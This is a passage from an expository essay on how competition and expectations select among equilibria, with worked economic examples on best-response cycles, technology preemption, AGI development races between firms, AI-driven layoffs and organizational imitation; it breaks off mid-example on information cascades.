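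Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so no firm can do better by switching alone. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population reaches it. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, note that in symmetric games with two strategies, the basins are the same under replicator and best-response dynamics. They then construct games with three strategies in which an equilibrium's basins under the two processes have an arbitrarily small overlap, so almost every starting point that leads to that equilibrium under one process leads elsewhere under the other.

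The disagreement is not always so extreme. Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, identifies conditions that guarantee a substantial overlap, including an unstable equilibrium in which every strategy is in use. Her examples suggest that the overlap is usually large under these conditions.

Real populations mix these processes, and a mixture can behave differently from each process alone. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* combines proportional copying with copying the best performer. In some games where people benefit from making the same choice, adding even a little copying of the best performer changes which equilibrium the population reaches. A forecast that gets most people's behavior right may therefore predict the wrong winning strategy.

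### Competition that never settles

Sometimes there is no final winner. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, each strategy beats one other and loses to the third, the circular pattern that Carlsmith described for competitiveness. The only equilibrium is for a third of the population to use each strategy. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 3, a population that starts at any other mix and follows best response will circle forever around a triangle of mixes instead of settling at the equilibrium, because losses outweigh wins.

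Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer compared this behavior with the replicator equation's in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (1995). They named the triangle after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who found such a cycle in a related learning model in 1964. At each corner, 9/13 of the population (about 69 percent) uses one strategy, 3/13 uses another and 1/13 uses the third. If people reconsider every two years on average, a new strategy becomes the best response about every 2.2 years.

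Under the replicator equation the same population spirals outward, so each strategy in turn comes closer to a monopoly before the next displaces it. The two paths look quite different, but the time average of the replicator path approaches the same triangle. Hofbauer and colleagues explain in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics* that this agreement in long-run averages holds for many games.

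Viossat used these cycles to build games in which competition eliminates every strategy that equilibrium analysis would predict. One of these games has six strategies. The first three form the Rock-Paper-Scissors game just described, and the last three form another. In the only equilibrium, a third of the population uses each of the first three. Nobody then has a reason to switch to any of the last three, which would lose 5/3 per encounter instead of 2/3.

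But the population moves away from that equilibrium. It cycles among the first three strategies until the third is very common. The fourth, which does well against the third, then becomes the best response. The fifth beats the fourth, the sixth beats the fifth, and the population begins to cycle among the last three. The first three now lose 1 in every encounter, and another strategy always does better, so nobody returns to them. From almost every starting point, all the strategies used in equilibrium disappear. Small changes to the payoffs do not alter this result.

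Viossat proved the same for the replicator equation in a game with seven strategies. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium* (Viossat, 2009), shows that in some four-strategy games, many kinds of selection and choice eliminate even the strategies that people could sustain by coordinating on a shared signal. This happens from a range of starting points, but not from almost all of them.

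None of this can happen in the 92-year example, because maximizing growth is the better strategy there whatever others do. Forecasts that competition will lead everyone to behave the same way rely heavily on that assumption. When the best strategy depends on what others do, selection and choice may each fail to reach an equilibrium, or may reach different ones.

The cycles also show that best response involves little foresight. On the day a strategy stops being the best choice in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game, 69 percent of people are using it, and over the next 2.2 years it becomes the worst. They chose it because it had the highest payoff at the time, and they will make the same mistake in the next round however many times they have seen the pattern. Anyone who could predict the next change would switch before it came, and if enough people did, the cycle would no longer follow the equation.

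## When expectations decide which strategy wins

The economists Matsui and Matsuyama (1995), in *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, studied what happens when everyone makes such predictions and gets them right. In their model, a large population plays a game in random pairs, and each person chooses between two strategies. People can change their choice only at random moments, which differ from person to person. A firm that has built a factory is in roughly this position. Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008), in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, note that the model also fits people who make one permanent choice and are later replaced by successors.

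Because a choice lasts for a while, people care about what others will do during that time. Each person who revises their strategy picks the one with the highest payoff along the path they expect the population to follow, giving less weight to later payoffs. Under perfect foresight, these choices produce the path that everyone expected. Under best-response dynamics, people instead respond only to the current mix of strategies.

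### An escape that fulfils itself

Suppose many owners each choose between competition and restraint. A competing owner earns 4 a year whatever the others do. A restrained owner earns 10 times the fraction of others who are restrained, so 10 if all are and nothing if none are. Restraint therefore pays at least as well as competing once that fraction reaches m = 0.4.

At the start, everyone competes. Owners revise their strategies at rate λ, so a choice lasts 1/λ years on average. They discount future income at rate θ. If they looked only at the present, nobody would switch to restraint, because an owner who shows restraint alone earns nothing.

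Now suppose everyone expects all revisers to switch to restraint. The restrained fraction after t years would be:

x(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

An owner who revises today will still be keeping to that choice after t years with probability e^(−λt), and discounts income from that date by e^(−θt). With these weights, the average fraction of restrained others over the life of the choice is:

(λ + θ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(λ+θ)t) (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = λ / (2λ + θ)

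If this average is at least m, the owner does best by switching. Owners who revise later have even more reason to switch, because more of the others are restrained by then. Everyone does what everyone expected, so the expectation of escape is self-fulfilling.

The average depends only on θ/λ, which measures the friction in the model. If owners discount at 5 percent a year and a choice lasts four years, θ/λ is 0.2 and the average is 0.45. Restraint then brings the equivalent of about 4.5 a year, compared with 4 from competing. The first owners to switch earn less than their rivals for about two years, but their later gains make up for it. If a choice lasts 20 years, θ/λ is 1, the average is 0.33, and the first owner to revise keeps competing. In this example, the escape stops working when choices last more than ten years.

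The escape isn't guaranteed, even with four-year choices. If everyone expects everyone else to keep competing, competing is the best choice, so that expectation also comes true.

However patient people are, no expectation can start an escape if m is above one half, because the average approaches one half as θ approaches zero. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to use either strategy, so restraint is risk-dominant here if m is below one half. Matsui and Matsuyama found that when friction is small, expectations can move a population from the other equilibrium to the risk-dominant one, but never the reverse. Oyama and colleagues explain that this is because a very patient reviser gives equal weight to every stage of the change, from nobody having switched to everybody having switched.

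### A race that starts the same way

Risk dominance depends on how safe a strategy is when others are unpredictable, so the risk-dominant strategy may not be the one that earns the most when everyone uses it. If competing earns 6 instead of 4, m rises to 0.6, but owners are still better off if all of them are restrained, because each then earns 10.

Suppose all owners start out restrained but come to expect that everyone who revises will compete. The average fraction of other owners who are restrained is now (λ + θ)/(2λ + θ), or about 0.55 with four-year choices. An owner who stays restrained can expect the equivalent of about 5.5 a year, so competing for 6 is better, even though restraint pays 10 on the day the owner decides. These expectations lead all the owners to compete, and each ends up earning 4 a year less. Because m is above one half, no later change in expectations can bring them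 back to restraint.

Slow revision, which blocked the escape in the earlier example, would have protected these owners from the race. With 20-year choices, the average is 0.67, and an owner who expects the others to start competing still does better to stay restrained.

### When history decides instead

Krugman's *History versus Expectations* (1991) examines when a population's starting point determines where it ends up and when expectations do. In the model, workers choose between an industry with a fixed wage and one whose wage rises as it employs more people. Economists had often assumed, following Alfred Marshall, that workers gradually move to whichever industry pays more today, so an early lead decides the outcome. In a 1989 draft, *History vs. Expectations*, Krugman objected that workers would move gradually only if moving were costly. If it is costly, they will also consider future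 wages, which depend on where other workers go.

He called the range of starting points from which the economy can reach either equilibrium the overlap. It exists only if:

r² < 4βγ

Here r is the interest rate, β is how strongly the wage rises with employment, and γ is how quickly workers can move. History therefore determines the outcome when people care little about the future, adjust slowly, or depend little on one another's choices. In Krugman's numerical example, with r = 0.1 and β = 1, the overlap disappears when γ falls to 0.0025. If γ is high enough, the overlap covers every starting point and history has no influence.

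The restraint example also has an overlap, where either strategy can win depending on what owners expect. With m = 0.4 and 20-year choices, the overlap runs from 10 to 60 percent of owners being restrained. Below that range, expectations cannot start an escape from competition. Above it, restraint is certain to spread. With four-year choices, the overlap runs from zero to 73 percent.

In a large population, no single owner can move the starting point, but in a group of ten, one owner can. If one switches to restraint, each remaining owner faces nine others, one of whom is restrained, and that is just enough to bring the group into the overlap. If the rest then follow as they revise their strategies, the leader's income over the whole future is worth 5 a year, compared with 4 if everyone had kept competing. The leader still depends on the others expecting the change to succeed, because inside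 the overlap they could just as reasonably expect it to fail.

Krugman also found stranger paths inside the overlap. Workers may move back and forth between industries only because everyone expects them to, or stay put until a sudden rush begins at a random moment. He thought most stories of the second kind "fairly silly" but found nothing in the model to rule them out. The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan had proposed a practical response to this kind of uncertainty in 1943, in his "Big Push" doctrine. Firms in a poor country invest if they expect other firms to invest, so he argued that development policy should get them all to expect it together.

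### Attempts to pin expectations down

Later researchers tried to narrow the range of forecasts that could come true. In *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001) let the payoffs change at random over time. They proved that when frictions are small, rational people have to coordinate on the risk-dominant equilibrium, so expectations alone can't keep them in the other one. They also found that history can matter if frictions are large and people are impatient. In that case, for some payoffs, once enough people are using a strategy, the rest have to follow. *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024) finds that whether history or risk dominance prevails depends on how people learn about the payoffs.

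Oyama and colleagues extended the theory to games with more strategies and players, mainly those in which a strategy becomes more attractive as others adopt it. They also discuss a three-strategy game by the economist Peyton Young in which two people who make the same choice earn 6, 7 or 8 each, depending on the choice. In Young's model, people respond to what others did recently and occasionally make mistakes, and over the long run the population spends most of its time at the outcome worth 7. If people have foresight and there is little friction, only the outcome worth 8 is stable.

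Foresight can also make every outcome unstable. In another of their examples, three players earn something only if all three make the same choice. One choice gives each player 2, while the other gives 8 to the first player and 1 to each of the others. When friction is small, expectations can move a society from either outcome to the other and back.

### Races with no such exit

All of these escapes require that restraint be the better choice when enough others are restrained. If an owner does better by competing whatever the others do, no forecast can make restraint the best choice, not even certainty that all the others will hold back forever.

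If the ten owners each want the largest possible share of all capital, each does better by reinvesting nine-tenths of their return than half, whatever the others do, because reinvesting more always brings faster growth. Better forecasts would not help them. They would have to change the rewards for competing, for example by punishing anyone who breaks an agreement. Whether the expectation of restraint can end a real race therefore depends on whether the competitors would hold back if they were sure that the others would.

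### Whether people come to share a forecast

Perfect foresight also assumes that everyone shares the same correct forecast. In *Rationalizable Foresight Dynamics*, Matsui and Oyama (2002) let people's forecasts differ and be wrong, as long as each person expects others to act sensibly on their own forecasts. Oyama and colleagues show that in games where each adoption of a strategy encourages more, if shared, correct forecasts can't move people away from an outcome, differing or mistaken ones can't either. This protects a population that has already reached a good outcome, but to leave a bad one, people still need to expect the same change at about the same time.

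Laboratory experiments suggest that it is hard to predict which strategy a group will settle on. Many use the stag hunt, a game in which two players earn most if both choose "stag," but "hare" is safer for a player who is unsure of the other. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, analyzed data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments and ran new sessions in which people played 16 versions of the game in every round, with a new partner each time. More people chose stag when it was risk-dominant, meaning that it was the better choice for a player who thought the other was equally likely to choose either option, but there were many exceptions. In the earlier experiments, when hare was risk-dominant, everyone in some groups chose stag by the eighth round, while no one did in others.

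In one of the new games, players earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare. If they chose differently, the stag player earned 10 and the hare player 25. Stag was therefore the better choice for anyone who thought the other player was at least 43 percent likely to choose it, a threshold close to that in the restraint example with m = 0.4. As players gained experience, the share of stag choices rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. Both results are close to an equilibrium, so neither refutes the theory, but the payoffs did not indicate which forecast a group would come to share.

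Many more people chose stag when they played one game per round instead of 16, even in a game where hare was risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* describes a game in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy that was both risk-dominant and best for everyone.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested whether groups could escape a pattern they had settled into. They divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, most with 20 members, who repeatedly met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, but they knew that, one by one, they would all come to earn more from green. Anyone whose partner chose the other color paid a penalty, which rose with the number of group members who had chosen that other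 color, so the first to switch paid the most.

If b is the gain from choosing green and p is the largest possible penalty, switching pays once this fraction of the group has switched:

0.5 − 0.5 · b/p

This threshold plays the same part as m. It is below one half whenever green is better, so patient people in Matsui and Matsuyama's model could escape blue if they all expected to. Andreoni and colleagues used a different model, in which people vary in how much they think their own switch will hasten the change. It predicted that groups would abandon blue if the threshold was below about 35 percent and stay with it at 43 percent, and it was right in 96 percent of groups. When members could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, which kept the bad norm in place. Those who led a change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more.

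Friction was low in these groups, since members chose again in every round, and they knew that everyone would come to prefer green. The groups that stayed with blue lacked confidence that others were about to move. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) analyzes one way to create that confidence. In its version of the stag hunt, each action takes preparation, and players receive imperfect signals of each other's preparations before they act. As these signals become accurate and easy to obtain, the probability that both choose stag approaches one, even if hare is risk-dominant. The result is theoretical and concerns two players, but it suggests that rivals stuck in a damaging race may gain more from letting one another inspect their preparations than from arguing further that restraint would be better for all.

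## Adopting a technology early because a rival might

Unlike Kuhle's stag hunt, where both players do best by acting together, a new technology often rewards the firm that acts first. Each firm therefore has to decide when to adopt it while its rivals make the same decision. Preemption means acting earlier than one would otherwise want to because one expects a rival to act first. It matters most when there are few competitors, because each can then see what the others do and respond.

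### Two firms and a falling price

The economist Jennifer Reinganum analyzed how two rival firms decide when to adopt a technology in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). In her model, adoption becomes cheaper over time, so a firm that waits saves money on adoption but gives up profit, especially if its rival adopts first. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and cannot change it, whatever the other does.

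Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year. If only one adopts, it earns 15 and its rival earns 5. If both adopt, each earns 10 again, so the technology only moves profit from one firm to the other. Adopting in year t costs 150·e^(−0.1t). With interest at 5 percent, a firm that earns 10 a year forever is worth 200.

A firm that waits another year to adopt loses 5 in profit, whether it would have been the first to adopt (earning 10 instead of 15) or the second (5 instead of 10). Waiting also saves it about 15 percent of the adoption cost, because the price falls by 10 percent a year and the unspent money earns 5 percent interest. This saving is 22.5 a year at first and falls to 5 after about 15 years. If both firms commit to their adoption dates in advance, they therefore both adopt in about year 15. This makes each firm worth 184 instead of 200, because it pays for a technology that leaves its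 profit unchanged.

The adoption dates coincide here because the first and second adopters gain equally. Reinganum assumed that the first adopter gains more, which makes identical firms adopt at different dates. Reinganum (1981) showed in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* that this holds for any number of firms.

### When each firm can react

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms watch each other and react immediately. In the example, the second firm still prefers to adopt in about year 15. If the first adopts earlier, in year T, the two firms are worth:

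Leader: 200 + 100(e^(−0.05T) − 0.47) − 150·e^(−0.15T)

Follower: 200 − 100(e^(−0.05T) − 0.47) − 15.7

The middle term in each line is the profit that moves from the follower to the leader before the follower catches up. The last term is the cost of adoption, discounted to the start.

| Year in which the first firm adopts | Value of leader | Value of follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 131 |
| 3.4 | 147 | 147 |
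| 5 | 160 | 154 |
| 10 | 180 | 171 |
| 15 | 184 | 184 |

Suppose each firm expects the other to adopt in year 10. Following would be worth 171, so each would rather adopt just before year 10 and get nearly 180. But the other firm can work this out and plan to adopt even earlier. This continues until year 3.4, when leading is worth no more than following. One firm adopts then, the other follows in year 15, and each is worth about 147.

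Fear of coming second leaves each firm 37 worse off than if both had committed to adoption dates in advance, and the leader does no better than the follower. In the survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Hoppe (2002) explains that chance decides which of two identical firms leads. Fudenberg and Tirole found that preemption always makes leading and following equally valuable when there are two firms, but not necessarily when there are more.

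### Why both firms might never adopt

In another equilibrium, neither firm ever adopts and each is worth 200. A firm that adopted before year 15 would expect its rival to adopt in year 15, so it would be worth at most 184. If it adopted later, its rival would follow immediately, so it would pay for the technology without gaining a lead.

Fudenberg and Tirole proved a similar result for technologies that firms eventually want. If the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best.

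Abstention works only because the other firm can respond. If one firm irrevocably committed never to adopt, the other could adopt in year 15 and keep its advantage forever, which would make it worth 231.

Abstention also fails if a sole adopter earns 18 a year and its rival 7. The rival now gains only 3 a year by catching up, so it waits until about year 20. A firm that adopts in year 10 therefore keeps its advantage for about ten years and is worth about 205, more than the 200 it would be worth by abstaining. Each firm wants to adopt first, and this competition brings the first adoption forward to about three months after the start. Each firm is then worth only about 155.

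The larger prize alone is not enough to cause this. If a sole adopter earned 18 but its rival still fell to 5, the rival would catch up in year 15. Adopting first would then be worth only 188, so both firms could still abstain. Firms can therefore find it easier to abstain from a technology that hurts the rival badly than from one that hurts it mildly, because a badly hurt rival will respond sooner.

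Foresight can thus lead a firm to adopt more than eleven years early or never to adopt. In the original example, the race starts only if the firms expect one. With profits of 18 and 7, it starts even if both firms would prefer to abstain, because each can see that the other has a reason to adopt.

### The value of waiting

These firms know exactly what the technology will earn. Firms that don't know have a further reason to wait, because they may learn more before spending money they can't get back.

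Suppose a technology costs a firm 100 to adopt and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal probability. The expected gain from adopting now is 10. If the firm can learn the value by waiting a year, it will adopt only if the value is 180, and at 5 percent interest its expected gain rises to 38. Waiting is still better unless the chance that a rival takes the whole market during that year exceeds about 74 percent.

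Hoppe describes how long American steelmakers took to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance that appeared in 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964. The furnace accounted for only 12 percent of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80 percent by 1980.

A firm can also learn whether a technology works by letting its rival adopt it first. In a model that Hoppe published in 2000, the first adoption reveals this to everyone. Firms race to adopt first when success is likely, but when it is unlikely enough, each prefers to wait for the other to take the risk. A slightly lower chance of success can therefore make both firms better off, because it stops them from racing.

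Hoppe also reports that Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets and found that late entrants did better on average. Almost half of the pioneers failed, which earlier studies missed because they counted only survivors. A firm that expects the pioneer to win may be making the same mistake. Firms that wait can also copy what has worked for others.

### Hospitals, newspapers and disk drives

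Preemption is hard to observe directly because a firm that adopts early may simply expect the technology to be profitable. Researchers look for differences in adoption that only a rival could explain, or build a model of the industry and work out what firms would have done without the threat of a rival adopting first.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, took the second approach with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in American hospitals. He used differences in adoption dates, local competition and demand to estimate the profits and costs of adopting a scanner. He then simulated other conditions to separate the effect of preemption from that of business stealing, in which a hospital's scanner draws patients away from its rivals. Competition substantially changed adoption dates and hospitals' profits, mostly through business stealing, with preemption accounting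 for a significant but small share.

David Genesove compared American newspaper markets between 1964 and 1967, when daily papers were adopting offset presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than papers elsewhere. Hoppe treats this as evidence of preemption, though it could also reflect business stealing, since a paper without a rival can't take readers from one. She also cites a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain. Firms' size and expectations affected when they adopted the tools, but the study found little sign that their place in the order of adoption mattered.

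In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues study American drive-in theaters from 1945 to 1957 and point out that preemption should be easiest to detect in markets of intermediate size. Entering early to deter a rival makes sense only in those markets, because in small and large ones firms already have a good idea of how many theaters will open.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) modeled disk drive manufacturers' decisions from 1981 to 1998. It found that established firms innovated later than new entrants, even though they had strong reasons to preempt them and could innovate at substantially lower cost. A new kind of drive took sales from an established firm's older drives, while an entrant had no such sales to lose. Established firms' reluctance to undercut their own products explained at least 51 percent of the delay.

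Preemption therefore seems to be real but often weaker than the ordinary reasons for adopting or delaying. *Offshoring under Oligopoly* (Igami, 2014), which studies the same industry, finds that disk drive manufacturers had more to gain from moving production to low-cost countries as more of their rivals did so. This is the opposite of Reinganum's model, in which each adoption makes the next less attractive.

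### Races to build advanced AI

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of a race to build advanced AI. Developers choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of finishing first tempts them to take more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to this kind of model, with firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. In this model, firms shift resources from safety to speed when the industry is more fragmented. Above a critical market size, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

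*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how this could happen with only two competitors. Suppose the first to deploy AGI gains 100 and the second gains nothing, but deployment has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which each loses 300. Deploying first is worth −50 on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −150. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each prefers to go first if it thinks the other will deploy anyway. A worse catastrophe lowers both values equally and leaves that preference unchanged, so in Tan's model it does not slow the race and only widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss.

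This result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will keep going. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which can stop for good, and the other can respond. In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

If the firms observe each other perfectly, they stop no later than when the chance of disaster in the next month equals the percentage by which another month's progress would raise a firm's profit if its rival stood still. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see this and stop too. But both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that will quickly learn of its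 rival's stop may wait for the rival to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Progress in safety research allows AI to advance safely at a fraction g of the maximum speed, and anything faster creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, the constant risk of disaster that would be as costly to the firms as the rising risk they face in a race:

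- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and staying at the safe pace forever is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. If the firms start level at the edge of safety, each gets 0.40 in the model's units if both keep to the safe pace and 0.345 if both race. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 by slowing down, so it races too. As in the adoption example, each firm does what it expects the other to do, and the better outcome lasts only if each expects the other to respond when it speeds up.

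Hidden progress makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can develop a system internally before its rival finds out and reacts, the larger the lead it can build. In the middle range, firms can sustain the safe pace only if this delay is short enough.

Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models but not in Tan's. Tan's reasoning applies to a competitor that is sure its rival will go ahead regardless, while Fudenberg and Koh's applies to one whose own restraint would lower the danger or persuade its rival to hold back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant it, they were describing a coordination problem, though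 executives' public statements are weak evidence of what their companies would do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that countries might also hold back out of self-interest. In its two-player model, the loser of a safe race still receives part of the value of winning, so a country that expects the winner's advantage to be small risks less by accepting a moratorium.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Those who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which suggests that people respond strongly to losing ground. The data did not support the researchers' preregistered prediction about levels of risk, so the experiment provides little evidence that greater danger makes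 competitors more careful.

### Firms that foresee the harm and automate anyway

Companies that use AI can also harm one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI even though they know unemployed workers will buy less from them. An automating firm keeps everything it saves on wages but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the sales that the industry loses as a result, N the number of firms, and k how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates the first of these fractions of its tasks, while the second would maximize their combined profit:

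Chosen by each firm: (s − ℓ/N)/k

Best for all firms: (s − ℓ)/k

In one illustration, AI does a task for 30 percent of a worker's wage, so a firm saves 0.7 of a wage. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry 0.35 of a wage in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates loses only 0.05. If k equals one wage, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Automation then raises each firm's profit by 1.6 percent of its original wage bill, instead of the 6.1 percent it would gain if they all stopped at 35. If only one firm stopped at 35 percent while the others went on to 65, its profit would be lower than if nobody had automated, by 2.9 percent of its original wage bill.

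Each of these firms does best to automate 65 percent of its tasks whatever the others do, so it is not preempting a rival and, like the ten owners who each want the largest share of all capital, gains nothing from better forecasts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more competitors widen the gap between what firms do and what would benefit them most as a group. The gap also widens if AI raises firms' output as well as cutting their costs, because each firm then automates more to win market share from the others, and these gains cancel out. A universal basic income or a tax on profits doesn't change the decision to automate. A tax on each automated task can correct it, and in this illustration the tax would be about 30 percent of a wage.

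Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His prediction does not show that Block acted out of fear of its rivals, since a company might make the same cuts simply to save money.

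The model also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase the industry's sales, and each firm would automate too little because most of the benefit would go to its competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely in the near term because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

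## Copying successful organizations under uncertainty

Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would soon follow Block in cutting staff. They might do so because they work out for themselves that AI can do many of their jobs, or they might copy Block because they don't know what else to do. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the standard account of this kind of copying in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), which asks why organizations in the same field become so similar.

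Part of the answer is competition, since practices that cut costs tend to spread. DiMaggio and Powell added three pressures that can make organizations alike even when the practice they share does nothing for efficiency:

- Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, such as a government that sets rules or a customer who buys only from certified suppliers. It also comes from what society expects.
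- Normative pressure comes from professions. Managers who had the same training and meet in the same trade associations take the same ideas of good practice to every employer.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who can't tell what works copy organizations that seem to know.

Sociologists use the term mimetic isomorphism for the similarity that results when organizations copy others under uncertainty. A firm may be uncertain because it relies on technology it does not fully understand, does not know which of its actions produced its results, or has goals that its managers dispute. Copying then protects managers, because a failed decision is easier to forgive if leading firms made the same one. Some firms copy deliberately, by hiring consultants to compare them with competitors. Others copy unintentionally, when they hire people who bring habits from their old employers.

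### Whom organizations copy

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) distinguishes three kinds of copying. In frequency imitation, an organization does what many others have done. In trait imitation, it copies organizations with certain features, usually large or successful ones. In outcome imitation, it copies practices that seem to have worked for others, so this is the only kind that requires evidence about the practice itself.

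In the version published in 1997, Haunschild and Anne Miner tested these ideas on 539 corporate acquisitions from 1988 to 1993. They looked at which investment bank each buyer hired as an adviser, a hard choice because a buyer cannot easily tell how much a bank contributed to earlier deals. All three kinds of imitation occurred, independently of one another. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation, but strengthened the other two only in some cases.

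Buyers copied outcomes only when those outcomes were very conspicuous. The outcome was the premium, the amount by which a buyer's price exceeds the target company's market value. According to a Stanford University news release, buyers more often chose banks that had advised on deals with low premiums. But they still hired some banks whose clients had paid high premiums, and Haunschild attributed this to those banks being well known and successful.

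A bank's fame may be evidence of its skill, so hiring a famous bank can be reasonable. But its popularity is weak evidence of good advice if buyers hired it for its fame and it became famous because so many buyers hired it.

### Copying the form of a practice

Organizations can also copy the same practice for different reasons at different times. In *Customization or conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) studied more than 2,700 American hospitals that adopted total quality management, a program for reducing errors and improving performance. Early adopters tailored the program to their own needs to become more efficient, while later adopters tended to adopt the standard version, which brought them legitimacy, meaning others saw them as properly run.

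Westphal and colleagues predicted that hospitals which conformed more closely would gain legitimacy but be less efficient, and they found strong support for their theory. Having more partner hospitals in the program was associated with less conformity among early adopters, perhaps because partners could show them how to adapt the program, and with more conformity among late adopters.

The quality program worked for early adopters partly because they changed it, whereas many later hospitals adopted only its outward form. Someone who only counted the hospitals with a program would have missed this difference and seen steady convergence on a practice that worked.

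### How strong the pressure to copy is

Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined 234 results from 51 studies to measure how closely each pressure goes with organizations becoming alike. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the adoption of similar policies, the averages were:

| Source of pressure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Staff with similar professional training | 0.31 |
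| Dependence on others for resources | 0.21 |
| Government | 0.13 |
| Many others have adopted the policy | 0.08 |
| Professional networks | 0.08 |
| Large or successful organizations have adopted it | 0.07 |
| It seems to have worked for others | 0.01 |

Imitation had a consistent but very small effect across studies. The average correlation for all kinds of imitation combined was about 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how alike organizations were. The effects of coercion and professional norms varied so much that they may be absent or even reversed in some settings, and the high figure for training is based on only seven results. The figure for outcomes is based on ten, but it is consistent with Haunschild and Miner's finding that firms copy outcomes only when those outcomes are hard to miss.

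Studies that compared organizations at a single point in time found stronger effects than studies that followed them over several years. Heugens and Lander took this as a sign that organizations may become more alike in some periods and less alike again in others.

Heugens and Lander concluded in 2007 that conformity improved an organization's reputation but not its substantive performance, for which the results were positive on average but very uneven. In their final analysis, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (2009), they concluded that it improved both, though they still described the influence of social structure on organizations as weak. A correlation cannot settle whether conformity itself improves performance, because if a practice works, the organizations that adopt it will be both similar and successful, even if none of them copied another.

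### When everyone follows the first two

Following the majority is often sensible because each member may know something useful. But a majority can form before its members have revealed much of what they know. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled people who choose in turn after seeing what earlier people chose. An information cascade begins when someone does best to follow the others regardless of their own information.

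Suppose 100 firms decide one after another whether to adopt a management practice that is in fact worthless. Each firm starts out thinking the practice is equally likely to be useful or worthless, then runs a private trial that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. Firms can see earlier firms' decisions but not their trial results. A firm that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own trial.

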